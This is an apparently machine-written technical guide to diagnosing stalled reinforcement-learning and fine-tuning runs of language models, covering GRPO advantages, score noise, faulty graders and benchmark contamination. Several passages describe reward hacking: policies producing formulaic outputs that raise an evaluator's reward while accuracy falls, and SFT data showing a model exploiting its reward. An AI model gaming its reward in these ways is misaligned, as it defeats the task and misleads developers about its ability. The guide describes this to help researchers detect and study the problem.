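# Diagnosing stalled reinforcement-learning and fine-tuning runs

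## What is a stalled training loop, and what can cause it?

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, where it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions or do a particular kind of task better. They mainly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Both methods update the model in many small steps. A stall is a stretch of training in which the model's real ability on the intended task stops improving, whether or not the recorded scores also stop improving.

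Because a stall is defined by the model's ability, the graph of a stalled run can be flat, falling or rising. Following one turn of the loop helps explain how.

### One turn of the loop

Practitioners call the model being trained the policy and think of it as a probability distribution over outputs. In training on math problems, for example, the training program draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to each one. As the policy writes, the program records the policy's probability for each token. A reward function then scores each rollout. If the score comes from a program, such as a unit test or an answer check, the reward is called verifiable and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The training program uses the rewards to compute an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better that rollout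 did than its comparison group. It then adjusts the model's weights to make tokens from rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and tokens from rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The updated model writes the next batch of rollouts.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about runs on small clusters, explains that most systems generate text with a separate inference engine, so the trainer has to copy the new weights to it after every update. This step is easy to overlook. If the copy fails, an outdated policy generates the rollouts, and the loss does not show the failure.

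At intervals during training, developers save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and test it on tasks kept out of training. The results of this held-out evaluation do not normally enter the update. According to walkinglabs' *Reinforcement Learning Training Debug Guide*, people use them to choose between checkpoints, detect a misdirected reward and decide whether to return to an earlier copy. The guide also explains that errors are more damaging in RL than in supervised learning, because a bad policy generates bad data that the next policy learns from, whereas a bad batch of supervised data usually spoils one update.

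### The GRPO advantage

A reward of 0.7 means little until one knows whether the question was hard. The older algorithm PPO deals with this by training a second network to predict how much reward to expect. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the second network and compares each rollout with the other rollouts for the same prompt. With rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ for a group of $G$ rollouts, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

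$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Later systems such as *DAPO* (2025) start from the same formula. If two of four answers to a problem are right, with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If only the first is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantages are roughly +1.7 for the success and −0.6 for each failure. A rare success therefore gets a larger advantage than a common one. When the reward arrives only at the end, every token of a rollout receives the same advantage, including the sensible early steps of an answer that later went wrong.

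The update has two restraints. Under the first, changing a token's probability no longer improves the objective once the importance ratio, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability at sampling, moves too far from 1. The second is a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, often the model as it was before RL. KL divergence is the average, over outputs the policy produces, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's, and it is zero when the two distributions match.

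Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are. If the policy gives two possible next tokens even odds, the entropy of that choice is about 0.69 in natural units; at odds of 99 to 1, it is about 0.06. A policy with near-zero entropy at every token almost always gives the same output for a given prompt. GRPO learns by comparing rollouts, so it can't learn from identical ones.

In a working run, these parts produce a visible gain. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question and raised its 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark.

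### How supervised fine-tuning differs

*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT and GRPO as methods that both change the probability of an output's tokens but differ in where the outputs come from and how they are weighted. SFT takes outputs from a fixed dataset and gives each a weight of 1. GRPO samples them from the current policy and weights them by advantage, which can be negative. SFT therefore gets a training signal from every token, even if the policy never produces a good answer itself, but it only imitates its examples, so they limit what the model can learn.

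In one of Verma's healthy SFT runs, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307 over 313 steps while the share of correctly predicted next tokens rose from 75.4% to 93.3%. But as Verma notes, these figures can look good even when the model writes badly from its own words, because SFT gives it the correct preceding tokens at every position. Like a rising RL reward, a falling SFT loss therefore doesn't guarantee progress.

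### Reward, score and ability

Diagnosing a stall requires distinguishing three quantities. The training reward is the score the reward function gives on training prompts. The held-out score is the result on tasks that the developers kept out of training. Real ability is what both are meant to measure, but nobody observes it directly. An independent check is a measure of quality that the training reward does not use, such as a second grader or human review, and it gives further evidence about real ability.

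Even with clean measurements, whether a run has stalled depends on how its developers define "ability". Researchers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that at least one of k sampled attempts solves. In one set of measurements, Verma found that RL raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of tasks solved within 64 attempts by about three. That is an improvement for a service that gives each user one answer, but a loss for a system that generates many candidate solutions and can test them all. Developers should decide which of the two they want before looking for a cause.

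### What a stall looks like

The three quantities can combine in four ways that matter here.

| Appearance | Training reward | Held-out score | Real ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything flat | flat | flat | flat |
| Reward and score diverge | rising | flat or falling | flat or falling |
| Collapse | falling | falling | falling |
| Rise without real gain | rising | rising | flat |

In Verma's first serious RL run, the reward stayed flat at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was too hard for the model, so every rollout failed and none had an advantage over another.

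Divergence is harder to notice because the metric people watch most keeps improving. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from an evaluator model that answered questions about each solution. The researchers deliberately kept training long after validation accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, and the outputs contained formulaic reasoning that had little to do with the problems. Giving the evaluator the true answer for as few as 1% of prompts prevented the collapse, which is good evidence that the evaluator's judgements were at fault. Verma reports a similar case without a learned evaluator, in which a search agent's training score stayed at about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

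A collapse is easy to notice, but its cause may not be obvious. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that validation accuracy collapsed at around step 300 when Qwen3 base models were trained on mathematics. At about the same point, the token probabilities computed by the training software began to diverge from those computed by the software that generated the rollouts. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run on a small Gemma 4 model in which training accuracy and the reward for correct formatting both fell to zero, with a spike in the loss and the gradient. A repeat of the run with the same seeds did not collapse, so a single collapse is weak evidence against a training recipe.

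The fourth appearance is the most deceptive, because the score rises even though the reward carries no information about the answer. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 or 0, chosen at random with equal chance. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, still rose noticeably. The model might have been so strong in mathematics that even noisy updates helped it, or it might have already seen the problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data, correct rewards brought steady improvement and random rewards brought no reliable gain, which counts heavily against the first explanation. The model also completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each.

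A coin-flip reward cannot rise with training, so only the held-out score could improve in that experiment. But Wu and colleagues also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 in their RL runs only brought the model up to the accuracy it already had before training when prompted without the chat template, the fixed wrapper that marks text as dialogue. Learning to handle the template would raise both a genuine reward and a test score without the model learning any new mathematics.

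### Where the fault can lie

The main causes of a stall sit in four places: the test, the target, the update and the material.

Contamination occurs when the model has learned from test items or close copies of them, so the score reflects recall rather than ability. In reward gaming, which most papers call reward hacking, the policy finds outputs that raise the reward without doing the task better, and every update makes such outputs more common. Optimisation instability occurs when stale or mismatched probabilities, numerical errors or overly large steps make the updates damage the policy or cancel one another out. In a data plateau, the available prompts or examples no longer give a useful training signal.

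*LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a multimodal model, describes how a mismatch between the sampling software and the trainer on just a few tokens can destabilize an update. A single token might have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling software and around 0.01 in the trainer, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the same output differ by about a thousandth. As such tokens became more common, entropy and gradients surged, and the reward then declined. On the choice of training prompts, *RePO* (2025) notes that when all the rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, the GRPO advantage is zero (a zero-variance group), and that this happens most on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

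The way a stall looks on a graph narrows down the cause but doesn't settle it. A flat graph may mean that the prompts are too hard, or that the model had already mastered the test. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) lists badly chosen settings, a misspecified reward and reward hacking among the possible causes of sudden drops in reward, and adds that disagreement between training and sampling software can confuse the diagnosis. The paper builds a version of the system without that disagreement to study its effect separately, and concludes that the disagreement alone is a significant trigger of collapse.

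### Why contamination counts as a cause

Contamination differs from the other causes because it need not stop the model from learning, but it can make a stall hard to diagnose. If a model starts at 95% on a benchmark because it remembers the answers, only five points remain in which real learning could show, so the run may look stalled even if the model is learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that, in RL generally, an inflated starting score makes a significant improvement statistically very hard to demonstrate. Contamination can also hide a real stall behind a rising score, as with Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it was trained with coin-flip rewards.

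A starting model that looks clean may still be contaminated. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) inserted five copies of two test sets into the early part of a 25-billion-token continuation of pretraining. By the end of it, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. After SFT or GRPO on uncontaminated data, the contaminated models again scored higher, in nearly every case by more than two points. With SFT they led only on the leaked tests, but with GRPO they also had a smaller lead on comparable tests that had not leaked, so part of their gain from the leak was real. The effects are small, the models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the error bars don't include variation between training runs. Still, the results suggest checking for contamination after post-training as well as before it.

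### Why the cause has to come before the repair

Each cause needs its own fix, and the wrong fix can do more harm than the delay. If the grader is broken, for example, lowering the learning rate only makes the policy learn to exploit it more slowly. More data won't fix a diverging policy, because the faulty updates keep damaging it whatever the prompts are. walkinglabs warns against the usual reflex of changing settings at the first sign of trouble, since every change adds a new variable to the diagnosis.

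Verma's search agent shows how easy the mistake is to make. The run broke down at step 1302 because the reward gave credit for good search habits even when the final answer was wrong. Outputs had grown until they hit the length limit, so Verma took the limit to be the cause and doubled it, but the run broke down again at step 1416.

Causes can also coexist or lead to one another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used SFT sets of 2,000 examples in which 5%, 10% or 20% showed a model exploiting its reward. (The paper calls this "contamination", though no test items were involved.) In all three small models tested, a larger share of these examples led to earlier reward gaming in the RL that followed. A fault in the SFT data thus led to an exploited reward during RL. *RePO* describes another link between causes. When a policy's outputs lose variety during training, more groups have identical rewards,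 so a problem that began in the updates can look like a shortage of useful prompts.

Simple bugs can produce the same symptoms as any of these causes. When Verma first trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, a 256-token limit cut off every rollout. The reward function had no complete answer to score, so the run looked like one on a task that was too hard. With a 1,024-token limit, only about 3% of rollouts were cut short, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. Other errors are harder to notice. The walkinglabs material notes that a run will still finish normally with a reversed reward sign, filler tokens counted in the loss, or a changed sampling temperature at evaluation.

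## Is the run really stalled, or is the measurement at fault?

A flat held-out score is the usual reason to suspect a stall, so the diagnosis can start with the score. Random variation and faults in the evaluation can both make an improving run look flat or a stalled run appear to improve. Repeating a faulty evaluation doesn't remove its faults.

### How far a score moves by chance

Suppose a model can solve a share $p$ of the problems in some large pool, and an evaluation draws $n$ of them and allows one attempt at each. The measured share varies from draw to draw with a standard error of

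$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For a score of 40% on 30 problems, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 30} \approx 0.089$, or about 9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ±17.5 points. For a score of 61% on 500 problems, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the interval is roughly ±4.3 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many problems.

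Tests with 30 problems are common because researchers often use AIME, a yearly American mathematics competition with 30 problems, as a benchmark. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices made while the model samples its answers. Changing only the seed shifted AIME 2024 scores by up to 15 points. In a separate ten-seed evaluation, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, its standard deviation over three seeds was only 0.3 points.

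The formula gives about 8.3 points for that AIME score, well above the observed 4.8. Its figure is higher because it includes the variation from which problems happen to be in the test, while changing the seed only produces new answers to the same 30 problems. Someone watching a single run keeps the problems fixed, so 4.8 is the better guide to how much the score varies by chance.

Noise in a checkpoint's score has a standard deviation of about one and a half problems. On a normal approximation, two equally good checkpoints would differ by two or more problems in nearly half of all comparisons, and a checkpoint that was truly one problem better would score the same or lower about four times in ten. A few such results in a row would make an improving run look stalled.

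Repeated sampling reduces this noise. Averaging ten evaluations of the same checkpoint cuts it from 4.8 points to about 1.5, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. But repeating a 30-problem test doesn't make its problems more representative of mathematics. Larger tests need fewer repeats but still some. *LongR* (2026) evaluated one fixed checkpoint three times on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning over long texts, and got scores from 35.8% to 37.8%. For models behind a commercial interface, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) points out that most providers don't let users set a seed, and that setting one doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Repeating the evaluation is then the only way to measure the noise.

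### Comparing two checkpoints

If two checkpoints were evaluated on different sets of problems, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be $\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$. In Verma's example, a trained model scored 90.5% on 200 problems and its base model scored 89.5%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.0 points, three times the one-point gain.

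Checkpoints from one run normally answer the same problems, and this allows a sharper comparison. A hard problem is hard for both, so comparing them problem by problem removes much of the shared variation. Let $b$ be the number of problems that only the newer checkpoint solves and $c$ the number that only the older one solves. McNemar's test, one of two paired methods that Verma recommends here, ignores all the other problems and calculates

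$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

If the checkpoints are equally good, a value beyond ±1.96 occurs only about 5% of the time.

Suppose the older checkpoint solves 305 of 500 problems (61%) and the newer one 320 (64%). Treating the scores as independent, the three-point gain is about one standard error, which is weak evidence of improvement. But if the newer checkpoint gained 30 problems and lost 15, $z$ is about 2.2 and the gain is probably real. If it gained 80 and lost 65, $z$ is about 1.2 and the gain could easily be chance. The totals are the same in both cases, so it is worth saving the result for every problem. With several attempts per problem, one can average them, take the difference between the checkpoints on each problem, and divide the standard deviation of those differences by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of problems, to get the standard error of the gain.

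Picking the best of many checkpoints biases its score upward, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one. Verma chose checkpoints of the search agent on about 36 questions per dataset. The apparent best scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, two tests of factual knowledge. On 500 questions per dataset, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and the ranking of neighbouring checkpoints changed. The 95% interval on 36 questions is about ±16 points, so chance alone could explain either drop. A lucky peak also makes performance appear to decline afterwards. The larger test did confirm that the fifth version of the training recipe was the best of its family.

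### When a second training run is needed

Repeated evaluation can establish whether a particular run has stopped improving. It can't establish that the recipe is to blame, because another run with the same settings may turn out differently. That takes several training runs with different seeds, and the number needed rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two recipes, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs of the same recipe, each recipe needs about

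$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Verma measured a $\sigma$ of about 5 points, which means 16 runs per recipe for a five-point difference, 44 for three points and nearly 100 for two. The $\sigma$ has to come from separate training runs. The wobble between checkpoints of one run measures something else, and using it gives a meaningless number of runs.

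Few projects can afford many repeat runs, and large models also vary from seed to seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times on Greek reasoning, changing only the seed. The scores varied more between those runs than with any change to the data or recipe that the paper tested, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. The language and length of the reasoning hardly changed, so one run may be enough to show that the model has learned a habit, even if it can't reliably detect a small difference in accuracy.

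Reported gains can also disappear under a more careful evaluation. Open-RS's developers trained a set of models by RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B and reported gains of 10 to 15% on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement; the first Open-RS model averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for its starting model. DeepScaleR, trained by RL from the same starting model, did improve reliably, from 28.7% to 37.0% on AIME 2024 and from 22.3% to 30.3% on AIME 2025. A team that trusted the originally reported Open-RS gains and then saw no further progress would try to find when the run stalled, even though it may never have improved measurably.

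### Faults that repetition does not remove

Two evaluations of the same version of Verma's search agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, a gap that noise is unlikely to explain. Verma lists a different data split, tool description, answer extractor, checkpoint folder or search index as possible causes, but leaves the conflict unresolved. These are one practitioner's runs on one or a few GPUs, so they illustrate how such errors arise, not how common they are.

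The most general safeguard is to evaluate the starting model in exactly the same way as the trained one, and to repeat this whenever anything in the evaluation changes. If the starting model's score moves by more than noise, the measurement has changed. Hardware alone can shift scores. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. But re-evaluating the starting model won't catch a fault that affects only the trained model, so the individual settings also need checking.

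A model trained with one chat template and tested with another may not show its gains on the test. Verma's catalogue of failures lists the signs as a rising training reward, a falling evaluation score, and formatting errors that are frequent in evaluation but absent in training. The entry doesn't describe a particular run, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored lower without their template. The direct check is to print one prompt exactly as the training and evaluation programs each send it to the model, then compare the two versions token by token.

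**Decoding settings** control how the model picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling picks at random, with a temperature that sets how strongly it favours probable tokens and a top-p value that excludes the least probable ones. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p by up to 8.

Evaluation settings can even reverse the conclusion about whether training helped. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model whose greedy score on AIME 2024 rose from 10.0% to 26.7%. In thinking mode, where the model writes out long reasoning before it answers, the score fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. Verma concludes that most of the greedy gain came from getting the answer out in a single attempt rather than from better reasoning. Evaluating the base and trained models in both modes reveals the reversal,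 and the results in the mode that users will run should decide whether training helped.

A grader must extract the final answer from the text before marking it. A rule that takes the last number nearly always finds something, so it looks reliable, but it may pick up an intermediate result. A grader that compares text character by character will reject 1/2 when the key has 0.5. Reading a sample of the outputs marked wrong and counting how many contain the right answer will expose either error. Verma's remedy is to ask for the answer in a marked box, count a missing box as a failure to parse, and compare values with a mathematics library. If the training reward uses the same extractor, the errors also affect the updates, penalising the model for correct answers.

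**Output length.** RL often makes answers longer, so a fixed length limit may cut off more of them as training goes on. The score can then stay flat while the model improves. If the share of evaluation outputs that reach the limit rises from checkpoint to checkpoint, the next step is to evaluate again with a higher limit.

In the case behind the 90.5% score above, the model's reasoning had filled a 512-token limit before it reached an answer, so the extractor picked up an intermediate number and the model looked broken. Verma raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, turned thinking off and accepted only boxed answers. Because all three changed at once, the result doesn't show how much each mattered. A higher limit also won't fix every long answer. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that longer answers were more often wrong even when the model had finished them.

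### Tests with no room left

A score can also stop rising because the test leaves little room for improvement. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K that already scored 81.7% on the benchmark's 1,319 test problems before training.

| Training step | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| 50 | 93.0% |
| 100 | 94.62% |
| 150 | 94.62% |
| 200 | 94.54% |
| 250 | 94.85% |

From step 100 onward, the highest and lowest scores are four problems apart, and each has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Verma reads the plateau as a sign that RL had drawn out nearly all the ability the base model had on this task, and says the run should have stopped earlier. That may be right, but with so few points left to gain, confirming it requires a harder test of the same skill. If the later checkpoints score higher on that test, the run hadn't stalled.

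The highest achievable score may be well below 100% if some of the problems are defective. A well-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks in which a model must change real code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI released the set in 2024 but stopped recommending it in 2026, explaining its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The company audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found material faults in the tests or task descriptions of 59.4% of them (about 82). Some of the tests rejected working code.

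If no legitimate solution could pass those 82 tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. This figure is rough, both because a model can pass a faulty test by luck or by memorizing the published fix, and because the audit covered only tasks that were difficult for one model, so the rest of the set may contain more faults. OpenAI also has an interest in the result. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that a leaked benchmark can make rival models look better and distort the rankings. But anyone can check whether a test rejects working code, so the finding doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives.

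OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, as the replacement, but in a later article it reported that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That leaves about 144 tasks on which a model at that level could still gain. If many of those were faulty too, a team training such a model would see a flat score whatever the model learned. Before calling it a stall, the team should have someone check the tasks that no checkpoint has ever solved, to see whether each description contains enough information to pass the tests.

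## Has the evaluation been contaminated?

Even with sound problems and a correct grader, an evaluation is unreliable if the model has already learned from the test items. A leak can make a learning model look stalled, or make a stalled model appear to be still improving, depending on how the items entered training and what training followed.

### How test items reach the model

Contamination is hardest to prevent in pretraining. Developers train on text from the web, and Wu and colleagues point out that this includes GitHub repositories that hold benchmark problems beside their official solutions. The leak happens before the run under diagnosis begins, usually in a corpus that the people running it can't search. It may inflate the starting score and make the run look flat, or stay hidden until fine-tuning brings it out, which makes the run look successful.

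Test items can also leak into the fine-tuning examples or the RL prompts, for example when a team merges several public problem collections or lets an agent gather the data. SFT on a leaked item directly raises the probability of its reference answer. The score climbs until the model has learned the leaked items and then levels off, producing a curve similar to that of a model that has learned a real skill and exhausted its data. RL on a leaked prompt has a less direct effect because the model is never shown the reference answer, only rewarded for matching it.

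Repeatedly choosing checkpoints on one test set also inflates the score, as the previous section explained, though strictly this is overfitting by selection, not leakage. The model doesn't train on the test items, but developers use the test scores to choose the final model, so it still reflects information from the test. If ten checkpoints are equally good, the highest of their scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above their true level.

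In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems of different difficulty, kept each model's best checkpoint on a balanced test set, and reported its score on the same set. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the hardest problems scored 81.5%, against 79.0% for the starting model. The 2.5-point gain is probably overstated, because the trained model's score was the best of several while the starting model was scored only once. Choosing checkpoints on one set and reporting results on a separate one avoids this bias.

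### An experiment with planted test items

Outsiders can't list what a commercial model was trained on, so the clearest evidence about leaks comes from deliberately adding test data to the training data, as Kocyigit and Yildirim did in the experiment described earlier. They trained a contaminated and a clean version of each of four base models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion. They leaked GSM8K and the short Python tasks of MBPP, placing all the copies within the first 2 billion tokens of the continued pretraining.

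The contaminated models' lead had faded by the end of pretraining, but it returned after clean SFT or GRPO, reaching at most about four points. SFT restored more of the lead than GRPO did in every model except the smallest Qwen model.

To separate recall from ability, Kocyigit and Yildirim subtracted the contaminated model's lead on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, from its lead on GSM8K. After SFT, this difference was greater in larger models, which indicates more false gain. After GRPO, it shrank with model size and became negative. They suspect that the leak had a general benefit under GRPO because the planted items were good training material and used the exact wording of the evaluation prompt. Some of that benefit may therefore be familiarity with the prompt.

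These effects are close to the limit of what the tests can detect. For two independent GSM8K scores between 30% and 70%, the 95% interval on their difference is about ±3.5 to 3.8 points. A two-point lead in a single model could be chance, so the evidence comes mainly from repetition across models and tasks. Leaks in real corpora may also involve more copies or paraphrases, and their effects may be larger or smaller. A gain of two to four points on an old public benchmark is weak evidence that a run has not stalled, even if the post-training data are clean.

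### Searching for leaked items

A team that has the training data can search it for the test items. A program converts each item to lowercase, removes punctuation, splits the text into overlapping sequences of, say, thirteen words, and looks for those sequences in the training text. Someone then has to read the matches, because short sequences also match stock phrases. Longer sequences reduce these false matches but can miss a problem whose names or numbers have been changed. Any team can run this search on its own SFT examples and RL prompts, but can rarely do so on the pretraining corpus of a model someone else built.

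A thorough search can still miss a leak if the test items were paraphrased or translated. Kocyigit and Yildirim cite earlier experiments in which such items also raised scores. A match also does not show that the model benefited from it. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) studied whether models benefit, but only for pretrained models, and left the effect of post-training to later work.

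A tester who doesn't have the data can fall back on the completion test mentioned earlier, giving the model the first part of each problem and counting how often it reproduces the rest exactly. The percentages below are from Wu and colleagues, who cut the problems at several points.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 80% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 80% shown | Llama3.1-8B, 60% shown |
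|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 17.8 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 5.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

The newer tests act as a control. Qwen2.5 can't have learned AIME 2025 in pretraining, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 5 of the 30 problems when shown the first 80%. Competition problems often end in a predictable request, so some matches are good guesses, and showing only the first 60% is a safer test. With 60% shown, the model completed 6 problems from AIME 2024 and none from 2025. With 80% shown, it completed 17 from 2024, compared with the 5 from 2025. Because both sets come from the same competition, guessing alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

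*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the audit to newer models and counted correct final answers. Given 80% of each problem, Qwen3-14B-Base correctly answered 58.2% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025, while a small Llama model correctly answered 2.8% of MATH-500 and none of AIME 2025. A correct answer is weaker evidence of contamination than a verbatim match, because a strong model may infer the missing question. AIME problems are also much harder, so a model with no memory of either test would still do worse on them.

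As a further control, Tu and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Qwen3-14B-Base completed 19.4% of them exactly and the Llama model 19.9%, so Qwen is not better at completing questions in general. Mathematics problems follow more of a template, though, so a model might guess some completions. Tu and colleagues regard a positive result as strong evidence of overlap but warn that the probe can miss reworded items. It may also miss a dormant leak like the one Kocyigit and Yildirim planted.

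### Membership tests, and why RL weakens them

A membership test estimates, item by item, whether a model has trained on a given text. The simplest uses perplexity, which measures how improbable the model finds a text of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Pretraining and SFT lower a model's average per-token loss on the texts they use, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model has seen the text. A variant called Min-K% averages over only the least probable tokens, on the assumption that a text the model has seen contains few tokens with very low probability.

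RL leaves a weaker signal of this kind. Its updates change the probability of outputs the policy generated, but the loss excludes the prompt's tokens, and the reference answer is used only for grading. A policy can therefore become much better at a leaked problem without assigning the problem's text a higher probability.

In response, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, looked for a different trace. RL often narrows a policy to one line of reasoning on the problems it rewards. Their method, Self-Critique, has the model answer a problem with greedy decoding and records the entropy at every token. The tester then shows the model its own answer, asks for a different line of reasoning, and records the entropies again. If $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two sequences, with zeros added to the shorter one,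 the contamination score is

$$\text{score} = \cos(E_1, E_2) \times \frac{\text{shorter length}}{\text{longer length}}$$

For example, a pair of answers with 400 and 500 tokens gets a length factor of 0.8. A high score means the model stayed on its original path when asked to leave it.

To test the method, Tao and colleagues built RL-MIA, a benchmark with known leaks. They added 15 of the 30 problems from each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 to the RL data, along with 50 puzzles from each of two sets of synthetic logic problems, and kept an equal number of items out of the data for comparison. They measured accuracy mainly by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen leaked item scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.64 on DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.51 and 0.53 for perplexity.

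An AUC of 0.70 is too low to judge whether a single item has leaked. If the scores of clean and leaked items follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of clean items catches only about 18% of leaked ones. On a 500-problem test with 50 leaked items, that means about 9 correct flags and 22 false ones. Tao and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of leaks found. For Self-Critique on the Qwen model, F1 ranges from 0.69 to 0.76, but flagging every item would score 0.67 when half are leaked. The AIME samples have only 15 items on each side, so a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for an AUC of 0.72 at roughly 0.54 to 0.90.

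Self-Critique is weakest on old public benchmarks, which are the most likely to have leaked. When Tao and colleagues planted half of GSM8K's test problems in the RL data of a small Qwen model, the method detected them with an AUC of 0.59. The AUC was 0.88 on the tenth of the problems that showed the least sign of exposure in pretraining, and 0.54 on a random tenth. A team checking its own run gets a far more reliable answer by searching its RL prompts, so Self-Critique is mainly useful for models whose prompts are secret.

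### When RL trains on the test itself

Leaked RL prompts may also raise a score less than one would expect. Chen and colleagues trained models by RL directly on a benchmark's test set and compared them with models trained on its training set. They call the relative difference the Oracle Performance Gap:

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

Both terms are test-set accuracies, and the subscripts show which set the model trained on. HeadQA consists of Spanish medical exam questions, and DeepScaler consists of mathematics problems. The accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent, were as follows:

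| Benchmark | Starting model | RL on training set | RL on test set | SFT on training set | SFT on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 35.5 | 52.2 |

In these experiments, RL training on the test set itself raised scores by at most 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues infer that the training and test items are redundant, so a good result on unseen items no longer shows that a model can generalise.

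Earlier leakage is another possible explanation. If Qwen2.5's pretraining data included the test items, both RL runs would have started with the same contamination. Chen and colleagues reject this because training improved on the starting model, but Kocyigit and Yildirim showed that post-training on clean data can revive the effect of leaked items, so that argument is weak. Chen and colleagues' results on Llama-3-8B are better evidence, since the model reached 43.8% on MATH whichever set it was trained on. Wu and colleagues found little memorisation of MATH-500 in the closely related Llama 3.1, so leakage probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

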